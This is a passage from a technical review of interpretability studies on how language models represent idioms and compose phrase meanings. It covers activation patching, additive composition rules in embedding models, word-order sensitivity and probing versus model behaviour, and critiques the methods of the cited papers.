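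The literal and figurative readings of an idiom take partly different routes to the prediction. The token after the idiom, "because", is the first position that can summarize the whole idiom and use it in new computation. When the researchers replaced the hidden state at "because" with one from a figurative paraphrase ("He would die because"), the figurative probability rose by up to 0.17, mainly in layers 4 to 10. To test the direct route from the idiom to the prediction, they replaced the hidden states of the idiom's own tokens and left "because" unchanged. Inserting figurative states lowered the literal probability by up to 0.25, while inserting literal states lowered the figurative probability by about 0.10. The direct route therefore carries more of the literal meaning, while more of the figurative meaning passes through "because".

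### How context decides

The researchers also put a sentence before the idiom to settle its meaning. "His breath rattled after every step" suggests death, while "The vending machine ate his coins" suggests an angry kick. They kept only cases where the context moved the model's predictions in the right direction, so the results describe successful disambiguation but don't measure how often the model succeeds.

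Even after a literal context, the model partly retrieved the figurative meaning. Removing the layer 1 MLP output in that context lowered the figurative probability by up to 0.33, while removing early MLP outputs after a figurative context lowered it by up to 0.62. Attention in layers 3 to 7 then helped correct the reading. Removing that attention after a literal context raised the figurative probability and lowered the literal one.

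They also let the idiom's tokens attend to the opposite context in one layer at a time. After a literal context, this changed the reading mainly in layers 2 to 6. After a figurative context, it had an effect as early as layer 0. The model seems to use context from the start but needs several more layers to override a familiar figurative meaning.

Larger models may favour figurative readings too. *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages* (Almheiri, Elbouardi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on idioms in 18 languages, using questions with four possible answers. In Chinese, Japanese and Russian, GPT-5.2 chose the right meaning for 97% of figurative uses but only 35% of literal ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 99% and 40%.

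The wording of the test probably exaggerates the gap. Each question asks what the phrase means, which may lead models to give its dictionary definition even when the context is literal. *Tug-of-war* avoids this problem by looking at how the sentence continues. *Memorization or Reasoning?* (2025) found that models are more accurate on idioms they have memorized, so recall also helps with figurative meanings.

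### Does the measured interaction come from the circuit?

The studies of Gemma and Llama both found that the early layers combine an idiom's words and begin to represent its figurative meaning. The studies used different models and measures, which makes this shared finding somewhat more credible. Neither study tested whether the hidden state at "cake" can replace all four words in a new sentence, as Patchscopes does for the pieces of a word.

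No study has connected the measured interaction between an idiom's words to the model components that produce it. Singhvi and colleagues averaged interactions over many expressions in GPT-2 and BERT. Gomes examined other models, as did Oh and colleagues, but neither study calculated interactions between words. Two studies combine parts of both approaches.

*Can Transformer be Too Compositional?* (Dankers, Lucas and Titov, 2022) studied models that translate English into seven European languages. These models translated at least 76% of figurative idioms word for word. When a model paraphrased an idiom instead, the idiom's words attended more to each other and less to the surrounding text than the words of a literal phrase did.

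The researchers then stopped other tokens from attending to one noun in the idiom. This changed the hidden states of the idiom's other words more in figurative uses than in literal ones. The experiment measures one word's effect on another's hidden state, not an interaction in the output.

Dankers and colleagues also removed information about figurative use from the hidden states, which turned between 27% and 40% of the paraphrases into word-for-word translations, depending on the language. They take this as evidence that the attention patterns and the paraphrases are causally connected. But removing information about how common the idiom's words were changed almost as many, between 27% and 34%, so the paraphrases may be easy to disrupt in general.

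*Rethinking the Idiomaticity Decomposability Hypothesis* (Mi, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) masks one word of an idiom at a time in BERT and ModernBERT and measures how much this changes the sentence's similarity to a figurative paraphrase, such as "getting through the difficult situation" for "weathered the storm". The paper treats a larger change as a sign that the idiom is more decomposable.

That assumption is doubtful. If "kick the bucket" means "die" only when all its words are present, masking either "kick" or "bucket" should destroy the figurative meaning and give a high score, even though neither word contributes a separate part of it. This may be one reason the scores correlated so weakly with human ratings, at 0.24 at best. The scores also did not support the theory that decomposable idioms allow more changes in grammar, as in "the question was popped". For idioms built around a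 verb, the correlation was close to zero.

Common idioms had lower scores in one of the models, BERT-large (cased). Mi and colleagues suggest that the model treats these idioms as single units. But the scores may also be lower because BERT can predict a missing word in a familiar idiom, so masking it changes little. Their analysis partly accounted for this by including the predictability of the last word, but not that of the other words.

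A direct test would use one model and one set of phrases. For example, researchers could measure the interaction between "kicked" and "bucket" in Gemma 2-2B, disable head 0 in layer 2, and measure it again. If the interaction fell while the words' individual effects stayed the same, the head would be part of what produces it. Near-synonyms could even replace masking. With *v* as the similarity to "That was easy", the interaction between "piece" and "cake" would be

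*v*("piece of cake") − *v*("slice of cake") − *v*("piece of pie") + *v*("slice of pie")

Gomes's experiments already cover the first three phrases, so only the last is missing.

Testing less famous idioms would also help. The circuit study covers eight very common English expressions, and the Llama study covers 245 that psychologists had used in experiments, both in models with at most 8 billion parameters. All these idioms probably appeared many times in the models' training data, often with explanations, so the models may process them differently from rare idioms or ones just defined in the prompt.

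## How ordinary phrases are built from their parts

Most phrases aren't idioms, and there are far too many of them for a model to store. A vocabulary of 5,000 adjectives and 20,000 nouns allows 100 million pairs, including many that nobody has ever written. A model that has never seen "magenta watermelon" has to build a representation of the phrase from "magenta" and "watermelon".

A phrase is compositional if its meaning follows from the meanings of its parts and how they are joined. The words in a compositional phrase can still interact. A red car is also a red vehicle, but a small elephant isn't a small animal, because what counts as small depends on the noun. Researchers therefore look for the rule that turns word vectors into phrase vectors, and the simplest candidate is addition.

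### Candidate rules

*How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?* (Nagar, Rawal and colleagues, 2025) compared six rules. In the table, *u* is the first word's vector and *v* is the second word's. A rule allows interactions if one word's contribution can depend on the other word.

| Rule | Predicted phrase vector | Sensitive to word order | Allows interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | *u* + *v* | no | no |
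| Weighted addition | *αu* + *βv* | if *α* and *β* differ | no |
| Multiplication | each number in *u* times the matching number in *v* | no | yes |
| Dilation | (*u*·*u*)*v* + (*λ* − 1)(*u*·*v*)*u* | yes | yes |
| Ridge regression | *Au* + *Bv* + constant, with learned matrices *A* and *B* | yes | no |
| MLP | a small neural network | yes | yes |

They tested the rules on embedding models from Google, Mistral and OpenAI, and on BERT. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, which search systems use to find similar texts. For a compound such as "bookstore", they obtained vectors for "book", "store" and "bookstore". They used each rule to predict the compound's vector from the two word vectors, then measured the cosine similarity between the predicted and actual vectors.

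A high similarity means little if all compounds have similar vectors. The baseline is therefore the similarity between the two compounds in each of 1,000 random pairs, such as "bookstore" and "seashell". The last column of the next table shows how well addition's similarities separate from this baseline, where 0 means that the two distributions overlap completely. The data were 8,956 English compounds.

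| Model | Addition | Ridge regression | MLP | Separation for addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.852 | 0.922 | 0.865 | 0.824 |
| Mistral | 0.854 | 0.914 | 0.854 | 0.829 |
| OpenAI Large | 0.609 | 0.767 | 0.673 | 0.819 |
| BERT | 0.891 | 0.932 | 0.932 | 0.289 |

BERT has the highest similarity for addition but by far the worst separation, because even unrelated compounds have similar vectors in BERT. In the three newer models, addition has an average similarity of 0.772, close to the 0.868 for ridge regression, the best rule. Multiplication fails in every model, with similarities of about 0 or below. One likely reason is that the product of two negative numbers is positive, so multiplication reverses the sign wherever both words' vectors have negative values.

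Ridge regression beat the MLP in the newer models, but this is weak evidence about whether phrase vectors contain interactions worth modelling. The MLP's last hidden layer had only 128 neurons, from which it had to produce vectors of 768 to 3,072 numbers, while ridge regression had no such bottleneck.

Nagar and colleagues also made up 10,000 new compounds, such as "zoodough". In Mistral's model, addition predicted these slightly better than real compounds (0.862 compared with 0.854). The model can't have stored a vector for "zoodough", so it must have built one from the pieces. The researchers conclude that compositionality comes from the models' architecture rather than their training, but this doesn't follow, because the models had learned about "zoo" and "dough" in training. To isolate the architecture's effect, they would need to test an untrained model.

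### "Red ball" and its paraphrases

Addition also worked for 625 adjective–noun pairs, made from 25 common adjectives and 25 common nouns. Its average similarity was 0.92 in Google's model, 0.89 in Mistral's and 0.70 in OpenAI's.

For a sense of scale, Nagar and colleagues compared the sum with paraphrases, using 12 colours and all 25 nouns. In the Google and Mistral models, the order from most to least similar to "red ball" was roughly:

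1. "red-colored ball"
2. the sum of "red" and "ball"
3. "ball is red-colored" and "color of ball is red"
4. "red" alone and "ball" alone
5. "color of door is green"

In OpenAI's model, the sum was no longer clearly ahead of the sentences in third place.

The sum ranks above two sentences that mean almost the same as "red ball", so the ranking can't reflect meaning alone. It probably also reflects the form of the text, since "red ball" is a short noun phrase and not a full sentence.

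Geometry partly explains why a phrase's vector is more similar to the sum of its words' vectors than to either word's vector. Suppose the phrase and word vectors all have length 1, "red ball" has a similarity of 0.7 with each word, and the words have a similarity of 0.5 with each other. The similarity between "red ball" and the sum is then (0.7 + 0.7)/√(2 + 2 × 0.5), or about 0.81. A phrase that is equally similar to two different words is always more similar to their sum than to either word, even if much of its vector comes from neither.

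The squared cosine gives the share of a vector's squared length that lies along the prediction. A similarity of 0.85 therefore accounts for only 72% of it, and the other 28% lies in other directions. That remainder is large enough that it could hold whatever distinguishes a phrase from its separate words.

An appendix to *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) illustrates why the baseline matters. It measures how well addition predicts the vectors of 5,000 word pairs in the text encoders of CLIP and similar image–text models. In one CLIP model, the similarity between the pair's vector and the sum was 0.90, and the paper takes such high values as a sign that these encoders treat text as an unordered bag of words. But the inputs all began with "a photo of a", and the two single-word inputs had a similarity of 0.61 with each other. By the same geometry, if the vector for "a photo of a bird,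 swamp" had equalled the one for "a photo of a bird", its similarity to the sum would also have been √((1 + 0.61)/2), or 0.90. The score is therefore consistent with the encoder either adding the two words or ignoring one of them.

### Word order

Adding word vectors gives the same result for "black hole" and "hole black", so reversed phrases directly test whether a model builds phrases by addition. *Assessing Phrasal Representation and Composition in Transformers* (Yu and Ettinger, 2020) ran this test on BERT and four related models. It started with 3,345 pairs of phrases that people had rated for similarity, such as "average person" and "ordinary citizen". Similarities between the models' phrase vectors matched the human ratings well, especially when each phrase vector was the average of its token vectors.

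They then kept only the 410 pairs in which one phrase reverses the other. People rated the similarity of "law school" and "school law" at 0.38, but that of "adult female" and "female adult" at 0.81. The models' correlation with the ratings fell sharply, often to around zero, and stayed below 0.3 even when the phrases appeared in sentences. In a separate test, classifiers had to recognize paraphrases among pairs of phrases that shared exactly half their words. Without sentence context, they did only slightly better than chance.

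Yu and Ettinger conclude that the models represent the words in a phrase well but show little sign of composing them. However, the weak correlations also count against pure addition. A sum would make the two phrases in each reversed pair identical, so it couldn't produce a reliable correlation with the human ratings.

Buijtelaar and Pezzelle (2023) found similar evidence for compounds in *A Psycholinguistic Analysis of BERT's Representations of Compounds*. They used BERT's vectors to estimate which part of a compound contributes more to its meaning, and the estimates correlated with human judgments at 0.39. When they reversed the compounds, turning "wartime" into "timewar", the correlation fell to 0.11. BERT's vector therefore depends on the order of the parts, although some of the drop may be because "timewar" isn't a word.

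Being sensitive to order doesn't require an interaction, since a rule can simply give the two positions different weights. Liu and Neubig (2022), in *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?*, found such a rule in BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and GPT-2. They took 823,000 phrases from parsed English text, split each into its two main parts and fitted several rules for predicting the whole from them. In most cases, the best was an affine rule, a weighted sum plus a constant. For one kind of BERT vector, it was

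"green eggs and ham" = 12 × "green eggs" + 20 × "and ham" + constant

The constant matters because these models' vectors cluster in a narrow cone, so they share a large common component. Adding two vectors counts this component twice, and the constant can correct for that.

The unequal weights barely distinguish a phrase from its reversal. If two words have vectors of equal length and a similarity of 0.5, weights of 12 and 20 give the phrase and its reversal a similarity of 0.96, and the constant can raise this similarity further. A rule can therefore have a high average similarity while almost ignoring word order.

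Liu and Neubig also asked annotators to rate how compositional 1,001 phrases were, including idioms and ordinary phrases with the same grammar. The rule's fit correlated with these ratings at no more than 0.19, although one would expect it to fit idioms worse. For the newer embedding models, Nagar and colleagues compared how well addition fit each compound with human ratings of how easily one can predict its meaning from its parts. The correlation was 0.28 for Google's model, 0.23 for OpenAI's and 0.22 for Mistral's, compared with −0.11 for BERT.

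The newer models are therefore only slightly better on this measure. Their clearest advantage is that addition separates the right compound from random ones. Nagar and colleagues didn't test reversed phrases, so their results don't show whether these models handle word order better than the earlier ones.

### Does a good fit mean that the model adds?

The hidden states used to generate text may follow a different rule from the phrase vectors in these studies. Many phrase vectors are averages over tokens (mean pooling), which makes them partly additive by construction. Before the first layer, when no information has passed between tokens, the average for "red ball" is just the average of two embeddings, apart from any information about position. A left-to-right model continues the sentence using the hidden states at "ball" and later tokens. The state at "ball" could contain a strong interaction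 that averaging it with the state at "red" would dilute.

The hidden state at "ball" is also partly additive by construction, because the residual stream is a running sum. Even if that hidden state were an exact sum, the words could still interact later, as in the toy model whose hidden state is *a* + *b* but whose output is an AND.

The interaction formula would test addition more directly than cosine similarity does. With *w* for the phrase vector, one could calculate

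*w*("red ball") − *w*("red cup") − *w*("green ball") + *w*("green cup")

As with the MLP outputs for split words, the result is zero if each word only adds its own contribution, as in ridge regression. Shared words and common directions cancel, so they can't hide an interaction. The 625 adjective–noun pairs of Nagar and colleagues contain 90,000 such sets of four. Some embedding models rescale every vector to length 1, which would leave a small remainder even without an interaction, so one would have to compare the result with the remainder expected from rescaling alone.

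### Adding the pieces of a word

Peng, Chai and Søgaard (2025), in *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models*, tested addition on hidden states from six text-generating models. They chose 3,432 English words that have their own token but can also be split into two other tokens, such as "limit" into "li" and "mit". They ran each piece through the model separately and added the two hidden states from the same layer. Because the sum might point in a different direction from the whole word's hidden state, they fitted a rotation on 2,745 of the words. For the remaining words, they checked how often the rotated sum was closer to the correct word's hidden state than to any other remaining word's.

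Addition beat multiplication and subtraction in every model, but its success depended on the model family:

| Models | How well the sum matched the whole word |
|---|---|
| Aya Expanse, Gemma 2 | well, in nearly all layers |
| Falcon, Qwen2.5 | well in early layers, then worse |
| Llama 3, Llama 3.1 | moderately before the first layer, then hardly at all |

The same groups appeared in versions of the models without instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions, so the differences must arise in the original training. Peng and colleagues suspect that the mix of training data causes them, but developers haven't published enough about it for anyone to check.

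When the researchers ran both pieces together, the match improved in all the models, and in Llama it became high in the middle layers. This fits the evidence that attention has to bring the pieces together before a model can merge them. But it isn't good evidence for addition, because the hidden state at "mit" may already represent "limit", so adding the state at "li" may contribute nothing. Testing the hidden state at "mit" without adding the one at "li" would show whether the sum is needed.

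In the version with separate pieces, the sum worked better for words with meaningful parts, such as "prepared", than for words without them, such as "limit" (split into "li" and "mit"). But it also worked for some words without meaningful parts. Spelling may be enough to pick out the right word, so a match doesn't show that the model composes meanings.

The sum can contain useful information even when the match is poor. In all six models, including Llama, a simple classifier could use the sum to tell words with meaningful parts from words without them. It scored over 80%, compared with about 56% for a random baseline.

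### Changes across layers and training

Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, tested how well adding vectors predicts sentence vectors at different layers and stages of training. They used 2,458 sentences labeled by the kinds of information they contain. For example, a request for an adventure film at a cinema in Newark has the labels "genre", "theater name" and "location". The researchers learned one vector per label, then added these vectors to predict the average vector of sentences with a new combination of labels. As a baseline, they shuffled the labels among the sentences.

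The next table shows results for a version of BERT saved at several points in training. The last column divides the distance from the real vector (1 minus the cosine similarity) by the same distance with shuffled labels. This is similar to a correction Liu and Neubig used. A value of 1 means the true labels don't help, and lower values are better.

| Training steps | True labels | Shuffled labels | Distance ratio |
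|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.988 | 0.988 | 0.98 |
| 20,000 | 0.879 | 0.772 | 0.53 |
| 100,000 | 0.920 | 0.832 | 0.48 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.955 | 0.915 | 0.53 |
| 2,000,000 | 0.954 | 0.909 | 0.51 |

The untrained model has the highest similarity, but only because it gives all sentences nearly the same vector. This comparison suggests that training matters, and the argument that compositionality comes from the architecture lacks one like it. Measured by the ratio, compositionality appears within the first 20,000 steps and then hardly changes, although Guo and colleagues say that it increases steadily during training.

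They also report that in SBERT, a six-layer sentence-embedding model, compositionality rises through the layers and falls abruptly at the last. Raw similarity drops from 0.94 to 0.78 there, but the shuffled baseline drops further, from 0.83 to 0.49. The ratio therefore worsens only from 0.34 to 0.44, which is still better than the 0.51 before the first layer.

Shared words may explain part of the effect. Even in the untrained model, the correct combination of labels was among the five best matches 44% of the time, the same as after a million training steps. There were 90 combinations, so guessing would succeed about 6% of the time. An untrained network has not learned anything about genres or locations, but sentences with the same labels tend to contain the same words, and those words still affect its vectors.

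### Representation and behaviour

For phrases too, what the hidden states contain may differ from what the model's answers show. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, compared the two in Llama 2, CodeLlama, Qwen2.5-Coder and Gemma 2. From each family they took a base model, an instruction-tuned version and a larger model, with 2 to 14 billion parameters. They used three tasks:

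- AddOne asks whether a sentence with an adjective implies the same sentence without it. If a runner set a new record, the runner set a record, but the arrest of an alleged thief may not be the arrest of a thief.
- PLANE asks whether an adjective carries over to a broader category, as "red" does from cars to vehicles and "small" doesn't from elephants to animals.
- CompComb asks which of two words is closer to a noun. For "coat", the answer is "trenchcoat", not "turncoat". It has only 45 examples.

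The researchers measured behaviour by prompting the models and by comparing the probabilities of the possible answers. They measured what the hidden states contain by training linear probes on every fifth layer for AddOne and PLANE. For CompComb, they checked whether the hidden state for "coat" was closer to the one for "trenchcoat" than to the one for "turncoat".

The hidden states gave better results than a random baseline in all the families, usually with a peak in the middle layers for AddOne and PLANE. Instruction tuning and size made little difference. Behaviour varied much more, as the AddOne scores show (weighted F1, with a maximum of 100):

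| Family | Base | Instruction-tuned | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 78.0 | 18.0 | 78.5 |
| CodeLlama | 78.5 | 75.4 | 54.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 77.6 | 20.9 | 12.6 |
| Gemma 2 | 78.5 | 29.6 | 59.8 |

Dhar and colleagues conclude that models reliably develop compositional representations but don't consistently turn them into correct answers. The gap is largest in cases such as Llama 2, where instruction tuning cuts the score from 78 to 18 but barely changes the probe results.

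Much of this may simply reflect a tendency to give one answer regardless of the question. Three models have exactly the same AddOne score, 78.49, which a model would get by always giving the more common answer if that answer were correct about 85% of the time. On PLANE, five of the twelve models score exactly 33.33, the score for always giving the same answer when the two answers are equally common. The high AddOne scores may therefore show no understanding of adjectives. The lowest AddOne scores are far below the roughly 57 expected from random guessing, so those models probably favoured the rarer answer. Instruction tuning may have changed which answer the models tend to give rather than how well they compose phrases.

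The probes also had an advantage because they could learn what the task requires from training examples (4,481 for AddOne and 60,012 for PLANE), while the model had only its prompt. A probe might do well on PLANE just by recognizing the adjective, since "small" fails to carry over for many nouns and "red" carries over for most. That would require information about the separate words but no representation of the phrase.

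Dhar and colleagues acknowledge that their probes don't show whether the models use the information the probes detect, and they suggest activation patching as a next step. To test addition as well, researchers could replace the hidden state at "elephant" in "small elephant" with the sum of the usual state for "elephant" and the average effect of "small" on other nouns. If a model that normally answers correctly still answered that a small elephant is not a small animal, the sum would be enough for that judgment. If its answer changed but it still got "red car" right after the same treatment, the original state must have contained information about "small elephant" that addition leaves out.
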